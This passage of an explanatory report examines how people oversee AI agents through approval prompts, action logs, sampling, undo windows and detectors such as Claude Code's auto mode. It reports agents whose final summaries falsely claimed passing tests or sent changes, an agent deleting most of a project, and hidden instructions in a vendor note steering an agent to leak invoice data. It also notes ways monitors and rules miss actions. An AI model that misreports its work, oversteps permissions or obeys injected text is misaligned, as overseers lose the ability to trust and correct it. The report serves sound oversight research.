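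The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that blocks commands it rates as risky, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in attention of people who have to approve many mostly harmless actions, would produce this pattern, but it may not explain all of it. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked fastest.

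With over a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points. The larger doubts are about whether the figure applies elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, which probably made them less careful than they would be at home or at work. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a forged change of bank details looks like any other. An accounts clerk whose procedure is to ring the supplier might catch far more than 13.6%, and one who only reads the screen might catch less.

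Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved the actions, compared with 2.4% of those where the automated check decided. Unlike testers, these users had something at stake, but they had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. An AI model graded the severity of the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

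In everyday use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of plans. Plans appear less often, are written in ordinary language, and come when the user is thinking about what they want. But many of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach, and the users in *Plan-Then-Execute* accepted many faulty plans. The 39% rejection rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

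### What an approval request should show

A conventional approval prompt gives a reviewer little information. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an uninformative request contributed to the problem. The prompt typically showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

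Even a full description of the next step may not be enough for an approver to judge it, because a permitted step can complete a forbidden sequence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

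A thief can exploit the same weakness by getting a supplier's phone number replaced before asking for a new bank account. If the purchasing agent is allowed to update phone numbers without approval, neither request looks suspicious by itself.

To find out what helps, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of approval request. Each person made 12 decisions about an agent's actions in email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

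| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description (the conventional prompt) | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as with the log, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

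With the last version, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe actions as with the conventional prompt and took about twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. It is less clear how much the arrangement of the facts helped, because people approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions with the last version and 39 of 120 with the plain log. Each group had 20 people, who each decided on six unsafe actions, so one or two careless volunteers could account for much of the difference. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Given their data and model, the true effect probably lies in that range, which includes no effect. They also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a chain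 of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version.

The fuller requests also made people refuse more legitimate actions. If reviewers refused at the rates in the table, they would block about 830 of the purchasing agent's 9,990 harmless actions each month with the conventional prompt and about 1,420 with the last version. Reviewers at work would probably refuse fewer, since the volunteers saw violations in half the requests and had reason to be suspicious.

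Hossain and colleagues built the last version on four principles. It quotes the user's instruction word for word, gives the exact action about to run, states its combined effect with earlier steps, and links each claim to evidence, with any gaps marked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, adds a practical point: people also want to know whether they can undo the action. For the purchasing agent, a request along these lines might look like this (the details are invented):

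| Part of the request | What Oduya sees |
|---|---|
| The instruction | "Confirm every new bank account by phone before changing it." |
| The exact action | Replace the account ending 4471 with the account ending 9026 |
| Relevant history | The agent changed this supplier's phone number on 2 October, after an email from the same address that now asks for the new account |
| Combined effect | Thursday's payment run would send $20,000 to the new account. The only phone number on file is five days old |
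| Can it be undone? | Yes, until 2 pm on Thursday. After that, only if the bank can recall the payment |
| Evidence | Both emails and the record's change log. No earlier invoice mentions the new account |

The history and the combined effect would tell Oduya to look for an older phone number, perhaps on a signed contract.

A summary like this is reliable only if the record behind it is. Hossain and colleagues base theirs on a log of what the agent did rather than on the agent's description of it. Even so, the monitoring software behind their request missed some violations when they tested it separately. They warn that reviewers could trust a confident but wrong summary too much, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice one.

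### Why asking about everything can be less safe

If a reviewer's attention declines with every request, each harmless action sent for review leaves less attention for the harmful ones. Turan (2026) simulates this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by a programming agent, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

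The chance that the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests have come before. For the *n*th request it is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that the chance falls by two percentage points with each request. It is 60% at the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

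Dangerous actions can therefore get through either because the software runs them without asking or because a tired reviewer approves them. If the software asks about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through at a capacity of 25. Asking about 64% of actions works best and reduces this to 42%. Some of the low-scoring actions that then run without review are dangerous, but this loss is smaller than the gain from the reviewer reaching the higher-scoring actions while still alert. At a capacity of 50, asking about 72% of actions works best, and 22% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 39% when the software asks about everything.

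Turan's figures come from a model, not from measurements of people. He chose the shape of the decline himself, and he says that the result follows from that choice. The model's reviewer starts out perfect and never takes a break, and two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, so we can learn little about a real office from the percentages. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but even early on they caught only about 17%, far below the model's starting point.

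The simulation does show that a company can't assume more requests mean more safety. How many requests are too many depends on the reviewer and on how well the software picks out risky actions, so others can't work out their own limit from Turan's numbers. People can also take part without answering every request, for instance by writing rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of every action and with an automated reviewer.

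### How much time approval takes

If Oduya had to approve all 10,000 of the purchasing agent's monthly actions, he would have about 455 to approve on each of 22 working days. At 16.3 seconds each, the median for the conventional prompt, this would take him about 2.1 hours a day, or 45 hours a month. At 33.2 seconds each, the median for the fuller request, it would take about 4.2 hours a day, or 92 hours a month. He has 26 hours a month, and neither total includes phone calls to suppliers.

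If the approval rates from the interface study held, the fuller request would be well worth its 47 extra hours of work a month, because it would save the company $62,000. Of the ten harmful actions a month, the conventional prompt would let through 5.5 on average, at a cost of $110,000, and the fuller request 2.4, at about $48,000. But the study's volunteers made only 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. Oduya would make 455 a day and meet a harmful action about every second day. If his catch rate fell to the 5% that Anthropic's testers reached after 50 prompts, the company would lose $190,000 a month, only $10,000 less than with no review. Under his role record, he reviews ten bank changes a week, so he can give each one far more attention.

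Software developers propose changes to code through pull requests, which a colleague usually checks before the changes join the shared version. This check is a form of pre-approval. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

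The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI reviewers made up for much of the decline, and the share of changes they checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

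The share of the company's changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is some evidence that thinner review did no sudden damage, and it counts against treating every approval without comment as a failure. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects and security incidents, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools.

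The evidence is mixed on whether people approve AI-written code without checking it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median difference of 8.1 percentage points. That comparison may partly reflect which developers use AI most. Comments per line of code fell for all changes, including those without AI, which suggests that the growing volume of code affects how people review everything.

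### Signs that approval has stopped working

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. If ten of the purchasing agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. The evidence is stronger if the company knows that some requests contain ordinary errors, such as duplicate orders or wrong quantities, and reviewers never refuse those either. Comparing a reviewer's approval rates on quiet and busy days also helps. If the rate climbs towards 100% whenever the queue is long, the reviewer is probably clearing the queue instead of checking.

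Decisions made within seconds are stronger evidence that the reviewer did not check properly. The software can record when a request was opened and when the reviewer answered it, and the owner can compare the time between them with the shortest time a proper check could take. If reviewers must ring the supplier before approving a change of bank details, an approval after eight seconds means that nobody rang. Long times are weaker evidence of a proper check, because the request may have sat open while the reviewer did something else.

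Some people stop getting approval requests because they have given the agent broad standing permissions. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to let system commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a common programming language to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

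Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In one of these cases, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Standing permissions can also make the approval records look better than they should. The reviewer may answer the few remaining requests carefully while the riskiest actions no longer appear in the records. If Oduya once clicked "always allow" for a trusted supplier, the next change to that supplier's bank account will go through without a request. The owner therefore has to check the permission settings as well as the decisions.

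## Reviewing actions after they have happened

If an old "always allow" setting lets a forged change of bank details through without an approval request, somebody can still find it later in the record of the agent's actions. In post-hoc review, a reviewer picks some actions from that record, works out what happened and why, undoes what they still can, and gets the cause fixed.

### One order from record to repair

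Suppose Martin Oduya is checking his weekly 100 stationery orders and finds an order for 40 toner cartridges. The log shows that the agent ordered the same 40 cartridges three days earlier. He opens the emails behind the two orders and finds that an employee had replied to the first confirmation to ask when the toner would arrive. The email program had copied the original request underneath the reply, and the agent treated the copy as a new request.

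Oduya cancels the second order, which the supplier allows until it ships, and saves the price of 40 cartridges. He then searches the log for other orders that followed a reply and finds four more duplicates. Cancelling an order doesn't prevent new duplicates, so Joan Whitlock, the agent's owner, has IT add a step that looks for open orders of the same item. A month later, Oduya searches the log again to see whether the duplicates have stopped.

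### What a usable record holds

Oduya could trace the mistake because the log held more than a list of orders. An entry for the second toner order might look like this (the details are invented):

| What the record holds | Entry for the toner order |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted | Purchasing agent, under its own account, with its software version |
| On whose authority | An employee's request, under the agent's standing permission to order up to $5,000 |
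| The exact input | The full text of the employee's reply, including the copied request |
| The exact action | 40 toner cartridges, with item number, supplier and price |
| The effect | Supplier confirmed the order; $2,400 charged to the stationery budget |
| The time | 1 October 2026, 10:42 |
| Links to earlier actions | Same email thread as the order of 28 September |

Without the input, Oduya would have seen two identical orders and could not have told whether the second was a duplicate or the printer was busy enough to need both. The effect needs its own entry because, as with approval requests, a reviewer can't always tell from a command what it does.

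Links between log entries let a reviewer follow a sequence of actions. Hossain and colleagues built software that records which files went into each new file and treats the new file as possibly containing anything from the old ones. A reviewer can then trace a harmless-looking report back to the confidential invoice rows inside it. If part of the history is missing, the software marks the case as unknown rather than safe.

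The agent must not be able to edit the log. The company also has to keep entries for as long as harm could take to appear, which may be longer than any legal minimum.

### Why the agent's own report can't replace the record

Most agents finish a task with a short message about what they did, and reviewers may be tempted to read that instead of the log. The software around the agent writes the log as each action runs, so the agent does not write any of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used programming agents.

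The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. But reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code as in other sessions, so a reader can't judge whether a session went well by how complete its report is.

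Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the order of steps in each report with the agent's original plan and with the log. When the agent had followed its plan, the report matched the log well. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the log, so the reports were least faithful when a reader would most need them to be accurate. The measure is coarse, because four claims make a short sequence to compare, but the relationship held after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the plan, the log and the report.

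They also checked 99 claims by hand. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code but had never done so. The log supported 36 of the 99 claims. The sample deliberately included claims that an AI model had already doubted, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often agents' claims are false. The same AI model accepted 66 of the 99, so a company that uses AI to check an agent's report against its log may get too favourable an answer.

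All the sessions involved programming, and 83% used Claude Code. A purchasing agent's reports might be better or worse, but Oduya can avoid the question by reading the log first.

### How well people find errors in a record

A complete record helps only if people can find the mistakes in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent carried out tasks in a web browser, and its record listed its plan and actions, with explanations and screenshots.

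In the opening study, people ran tasks with an agent and checked the results themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In another task, one person read in the record that the agent had put three items in a restaurant order and believed it, although the basket held two.

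The researchers then tried different summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flow chart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

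In the final study, the researchers compared the original interface with a new one that added the checklist, with highlights and links, to the full record. Each participant judged eight answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
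| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they were more confident when they missed one. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. They made slightly more correct judgements with the new interface because they rejected fewer right answers.

The study had so few participants that these differences are uncertain. The range of plausible values for the time saved includes zero, and the range for confidence only just excludes it. The false confidence may have come partly from the checklist being based on the agent's own account, so that it showed a green tick wherever the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A checklist based on an independent log might not mislead people this way, but the study didn't test one.

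In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who read a full log rated their workload at 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for those who saw a conventional prompt. When the agent's task had taken 12 steps, the log readers approved 20 of 60 unsafe actions. They were deciding whether to allow an action before it happened, so the experiment is evidence about reading logs and not about post-hoc review as a whole.

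### Choosing which actions to examine

Reviewers rarely have time to review every action. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of June 2026 records from GitHub Copilot, another programming agent. The sample covered 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to AI models, or about 59 calls per session. Nearly every call came with an action, such as running a command.

The simplest way to choose which actions to review is at random. Every action is equally likely to be chosen, so a random sample can turn up kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, and the company can use it to estimate how common they are. But it misses most of the harm when harmful actions are rare.

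Choosing which actions to review by value or risk focuses the reviewer's time where a mistake would do the most harm. If Oduya checks the largest payments, he will find an invoice with an extra zero, but he will miss the thief who keeps each invoice just under the threshold. He will also miss actions that move no money themselves but make large losses possible, such as replacing a supplier's phone number.

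A reviewer can also examine every action of one type, such as all changes to supplier records. This catches a change to a supplier's phone number regardless of the amount of money involved, but only if somebody already knew that phone numbers matter.

Other harm becomes visible only across many actions. Thirty orders from the same supplier may each look fine but together show that the agent has stopped comparing prices. Two suppliers may share a bank account, or the agent may place an unusual number of orders just below its $5,000 limit. The reviewer finds such patterns by sorting and counting a month's entries instead of opening each one. This method tends to miss a single forged change of bank details, which looks like any other change of bank details in a table of totals. The reviewer also needs to know what a normal month looks like.

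### What a random sample catches

The purchasing agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose Oduya reviews a random 5%, or 500 actions, and recognises every harmful action he sees. Each harmful action has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that he misses all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. He therefore has about a 40% chance of finding at least one in a typical month.

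To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten actions he is looking for, the reviewer would need to sample about 26% of all the actions, or 2,600. This is the share *p* at which the chance of missing all ten, (1 − *p*)^10, equals 0.05. At two minutes per action, the sample would take 87 hours to review, and he has 26 hours a month for all his reviewing.

Real reviewers miss some of the harmful actions they examine. If they catch a fraction *c* of them, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pc*)^10. The table compares three catch rates: 100%, the 70% used earlier for the purchasing agent, and the 54% from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study.

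| Catch rate | Chance of finding any with a 5% sample | Chance of finding any with a 26% sample | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 95% | 26% |
| 70% | 30% | 87% | 37% |
| 54% | 24% | 78% | 48% |

These are the chances of finding at least one harmful action. Finding one is enough to start an investigation, but most of the damage may remain. Even a reviewer who recognises every harmful action in a 5% sample will find only one every two months, on average. If Oduya could reverse each one he found, the company would save an average of $10,000 of the $200,000 it loses each month, or more if those he found led him to others.

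A sample with no harmful actions doesn't rule out large losses. If a perfect reviewer checks 500 random actions and finds none harmful, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all the agent's actions are harmful. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a month, that still allows for up to 60 harmful ones, which could cost $1.2 million at $20,000 each.

Targeting checks lets a reviewer see many more harmful actions if the company guesses well where they are. Suppose that 200 of the month's actions are changes to supplier records, that nobody approves them beforehand, and that they include seven of the ten harmful actions. If Oduya spends 200 of his 500 checks on these changes and the other 300 on a random sample of the rest, he will see about seven harmful actions instead of an average of 0.5. If the guess is wrong and none of the ten is a record change, he will see an average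 of 0.3. A wrong guess makes little difference because a fully random sample would include so few harmful actions anyway, but the company should keep some random checks so that it can learn if its guess was wrong.

### The case for reviewing afterwards

Post-hoc review doesn't delay the work. The agent can place an order on Monday and Oduya can review it on Friday, so harmless orders don't wait for approval or get refused.

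A reviewer who looks afterwards can see how things turned out. Beforehand, Oduya has to predict how an order will turn out, but by Friday he can see whether the goods arrived and what they cost. He can also read the whole sequence of actions, so he is more likely to notice when a new bank account follows a new phone number.

What he learns can then lead to changes in the system, as with the toner. An approver can also report a fault, but sees requests one at a time, usually with someone waiting for an answer. A reviewer with a month of entries can check whether a mistake keeps happening and show the owner how much it has cost.

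Mitchell and colleagues argue against relying on review after the fact. They point out that agents' mistakes can be damaging or irreversible and that people who review only the outputs miss some errors, so they want people to supervise agents as the agents work. Their point about outputs applies less to reviewers who can also read a full record of the agent's steps, but people with a full record still missed nearly half of the wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study.

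### Whether anyone can still undo the harm

Reviewing an action afterwards helps the supplier or customer it harmed only if somebody can reverse or contain the harm in time. Few actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's programming sessions, 0.3% of actions matched a list of commands that are hard to reverse.

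These figures look far more reassuring than the 40% of cases with permanent loss in Zhong and colleagues' collection because Anthropic counted all actions, nearly all of them harmless, while that collection holds only cases that went wrong. A small share of irreversible actions can therefore account for much of the serious damage. Anthropic also used an AI model to classify the actions, often without information about what happened next. At 0.8%, the purchasing agent would take 80 irreversible actions a month.

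A company can make some of these actions reversible by delaying when they take effect. An *undo window* is a period when someone can cancel an action with little effort or harm. The software might hold outgoing emails for half an hour, or keep deleted files for 30 days before erasing them.

Payments can have a similar delay between the instruction and the transfer, known as delayed settlement. The company could hold the first payment to any new bank account for a week and pay known accounts as usual. An honest supplier that changes banks would get one payment late, and the company would have a week to catch a fraudulent payment before the money moves.

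The window for reversing an action has to match the reviewer's timetable. If Oduya reviews every Friday and the window lasts three days, he can reverse only what the agent did in the three days before each review, or about 43% of the week's actions. To cover the whole week, the window must last seven days plus the time he needs to make the phone calls. In the example at the start, where the payment run was on Thursday and the review on Friday, moving the review to Thursday morning would help more than a larger sample.

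Staged changes stay separate from the real records until a person or the software accepts them. If a person must accept them, this is pre-approval of a batch. If the software accepts them automatically after a week unless someone objects, it is an undo window. When everyone is on holiday, pre-approval stops the agent's work from taking effect, while an undo window lets a forged change to bank details through.

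Undoing a mistake by restoring an earlier version can also erase good work. If IT restores the supplier database to Tuesday's version, for example, it also erases what colleagues entered on Wednesday. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built reduces this problem for programmers by saving a snapshot after each command, so the user or the agent can return to the point just before the mistake and keep the earlier work. A purchasing system would need to reverse individual entries, which it can do only if the log contains the old values.

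Once somebody has read a leaked password, the leak can't be undone. The company can limit the harm by changing the password quickly, but only if somebody notices the leak. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether and when users had noticed the harm, users noticed it at once in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people don't report what they haven't noticed.

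### Watching the agent while it works

People can also supervise an agent live, watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. This falls between pre-approval and post-hoc review. The agent doesn't wait for permission, so a watcher may see a harmful action only after it has happened, but they can still prevent the next one.

Anthropic's study suggests that programmers move towards live supervision as they gain experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

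Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight and are probably monitoring more actively. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that they don't intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and the figures don't show whether anyone was watching those turns.

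Interruptions are not always a sign of good supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't report how many. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default when Anthropic collected the data, which pushed new users towards approving. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

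Programming also suits live supervision unusually well. The user is often at the screen and can test the result, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Oduya has other work to do while the purchasing agent runs, so he would be very unlikely to see it replace an account number.

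Claude Code also stops to ask its user questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. The user doesn't have to watch for these pauses, but the agent stops only when it registers some doubt, so it has no reason to stop if it mistakes a forged email for a real one.

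## Reviewing only what is flagged

In flagged-activity review, a person looks only at actions that have been flagged. Rules, detectors and other people can flag an action, and an agent flags its own when it stops to ask a question. If the purchasing agent worked this way, Martin Oduya would never open most of its 10,000 monthly actions, so the review depends heavily on where the flags come from.

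### Where flags come from

The simplest flags come from fixed rules about the amount, the recipient or the type of action. The company could flag every invoice above $10,000, every payment to a new recipient and every change of bank details. Staff can read a rule and predict what it will flag, and the agent can't avoid a flag by arguing for an exception. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of programming agents, a fixed rule against destructive operations blocked one agent seven times.

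But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and it can't distinguish an honest supplier's new account from a thief's. It can also miss actions it was written to catch. Anthropic warns in its guide to configuring Claude Code that a rule matching the start of a command misses the same command written another way. A rule attached to the account-number field in the supplier database would be more reliable, because it would flag a change whichever program made it.

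Statistical detectors compare actions with the agent's normal behaviour. If the agent usually changes ten bank accounts a week and this week changes 40, a detector can flag the increase even though each change looks fine. Detectors need no list of known harms, but the unusual actions they flag may be harmless. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a monitor flagged harmless test messages because the test program sent about 250 a second and the limit was 60 a minute. One forged change among the usual ten wouldn't stand out, nor would duplicate orders if the agent had placed them since its first week.

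A second AI model can compare each action with what the user asked for, which neither rules nor statistics do well. Most such models work from the text of the request and the command, and that text may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to tidy and rebuild a software project. The command runs instructions stored in the project's folder, so it deletes temporary files in one folder and source code in another.

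Wu and colleagues built a check that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and gives the model a report of what changed. They tried it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and 7.8% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. They had designed these tasks so that the text hid the harm, which favours their method. On 682 tasks from another test, 6.7% ended in harm with their check, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems. Purchasing software could similarly try a change on a copy of the supplier records and list the payments it would redirect. The software has to block outgoing messages during the trial, because a sent email can't be taken back.

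The agent has the most information about its task, including what it has just read and tried, so its requests for help can be useful. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code asked a person in 11 of 180 steps. That count doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments. An agent also asks only when it recognises that it is unsure.

Staff and customers notice effects that no software was set up to detect. A supplier whose payment hasn't arrived will call, even if the change of bank details looked ordinary in the log. But these reports usually come after the damage. People also mostly report harm to themselves, so a supplier that the agent has paid twice has less reason to call.

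### Stopping the action or sending an alert

After a flag, the software can either hold the action or let it run and send an alert. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, calls these enforcing and observe-only modes. Noyan's classifier predicted which permissions an agent would need for a task, and in 21 of 100 test tasks it left out at least one that the agent needed. According to Noyan, those tasks would fail or wait for someone to grant the permission in enforcing mode, whereas in observe-only mode the work would continue and the log would gain some mistaken entries.

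Holding a flagged action for review prevents harm that people could only learn about from an alert. Wu and colleagues also tested Zhong and colleagues' file system, which relies on the agent to undo any damage after a command has run. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of all the tasks still ended in harm. In the other test, some agents sent out passwords, which no undo function could recall.

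The flag should go to a named person, either a specialist like Oduya or whoever gave the agent its task, and not to a shared mailbox. Reports from outside need a route as well. If a supplier calls the switchboard about a missing payment, the person who answers has to know to pass the call to Oduya.

The purchasing agent's role record already sets deadlines for answering alerts about large invoices. It also requires an invoice to be held out of Thursday's payment run if nobody answers the alert.

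Without such a default, the action stands if everyone ignores the alert, so an unanswered alert about an order has to go to the deputy, and then to the owner, while the supplier still allows cancellation. An ignored hold does less damage, but the work stays undone until someone complains. In both cases the software should keep a list of unanswered flags, because they don't appear among the reviewer's decisions.

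A detector can also fail to return a result. According to Anthropic, when this happens in Claude Code, the software blocks the action but leaves it off the list of recent denials. A user who checks only that list won't learn how often the detector failed.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the company installs a detector that flags 90% of harmful actions (its *detector sensitivity*) and 2% of harmless ones (its *false-alarm rate*). Each month, it flags 9 of the agent's 10 harmful actions and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Oduya gets about 209 flags, and only 4% of them are for harmful actions.

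In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of all actions that are harmful, the share of flags that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows what happens if the company reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.4% and keeps the same sensitivity. It allows ten minutes per flag, enough for a phone call.

| | 2% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
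| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 200 | 40 |
| Total flags | 209 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4% | 18% |
| Time to check them all | 35 hours | 8 hours |

Oduya has 26 hours a month, so he could check every flag from the second detector but not from the first. Raising the first detector's sensitivity to 100% would only increase the share of its flags that are real from 4.3% to 4.8%. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of its flags to be real.

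Most flags are false because harmful actions are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 10, 31% of the first detector's flags would be real, even though the detector would be no better. With only 10, Oduya would see nine or ten flags a working day and find a real one about every second or third day. He could reasonably conclude that the detector doesn't work, because he doesn't see the thousands of harmless actions it correctly leaves alone. If he dismissed every flag unread, he would be right 96% of the time, but the company would lose almost all the benefit of a detector that finds nine in ten harmful actions.

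Developers can reduce false alarms by making a detector less cautious, but it then misses more harm. OpenAI argues that people bypass a slow or noisy check, so when it trained an AI reviewer for code changes, it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, is one of the better documented detectors in wide use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts actions. Actions that only read files run without a check, and so do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because programmers can usually go back to earlier versions. Everything else, including system commands and web requests, goes to an AI classifier before it runs.

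The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could influence the classifier's decision, and the output of earlier commands because it may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always check where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number or made it up.

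More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security or skipping a required review. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the particular action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, and the agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion would have been irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

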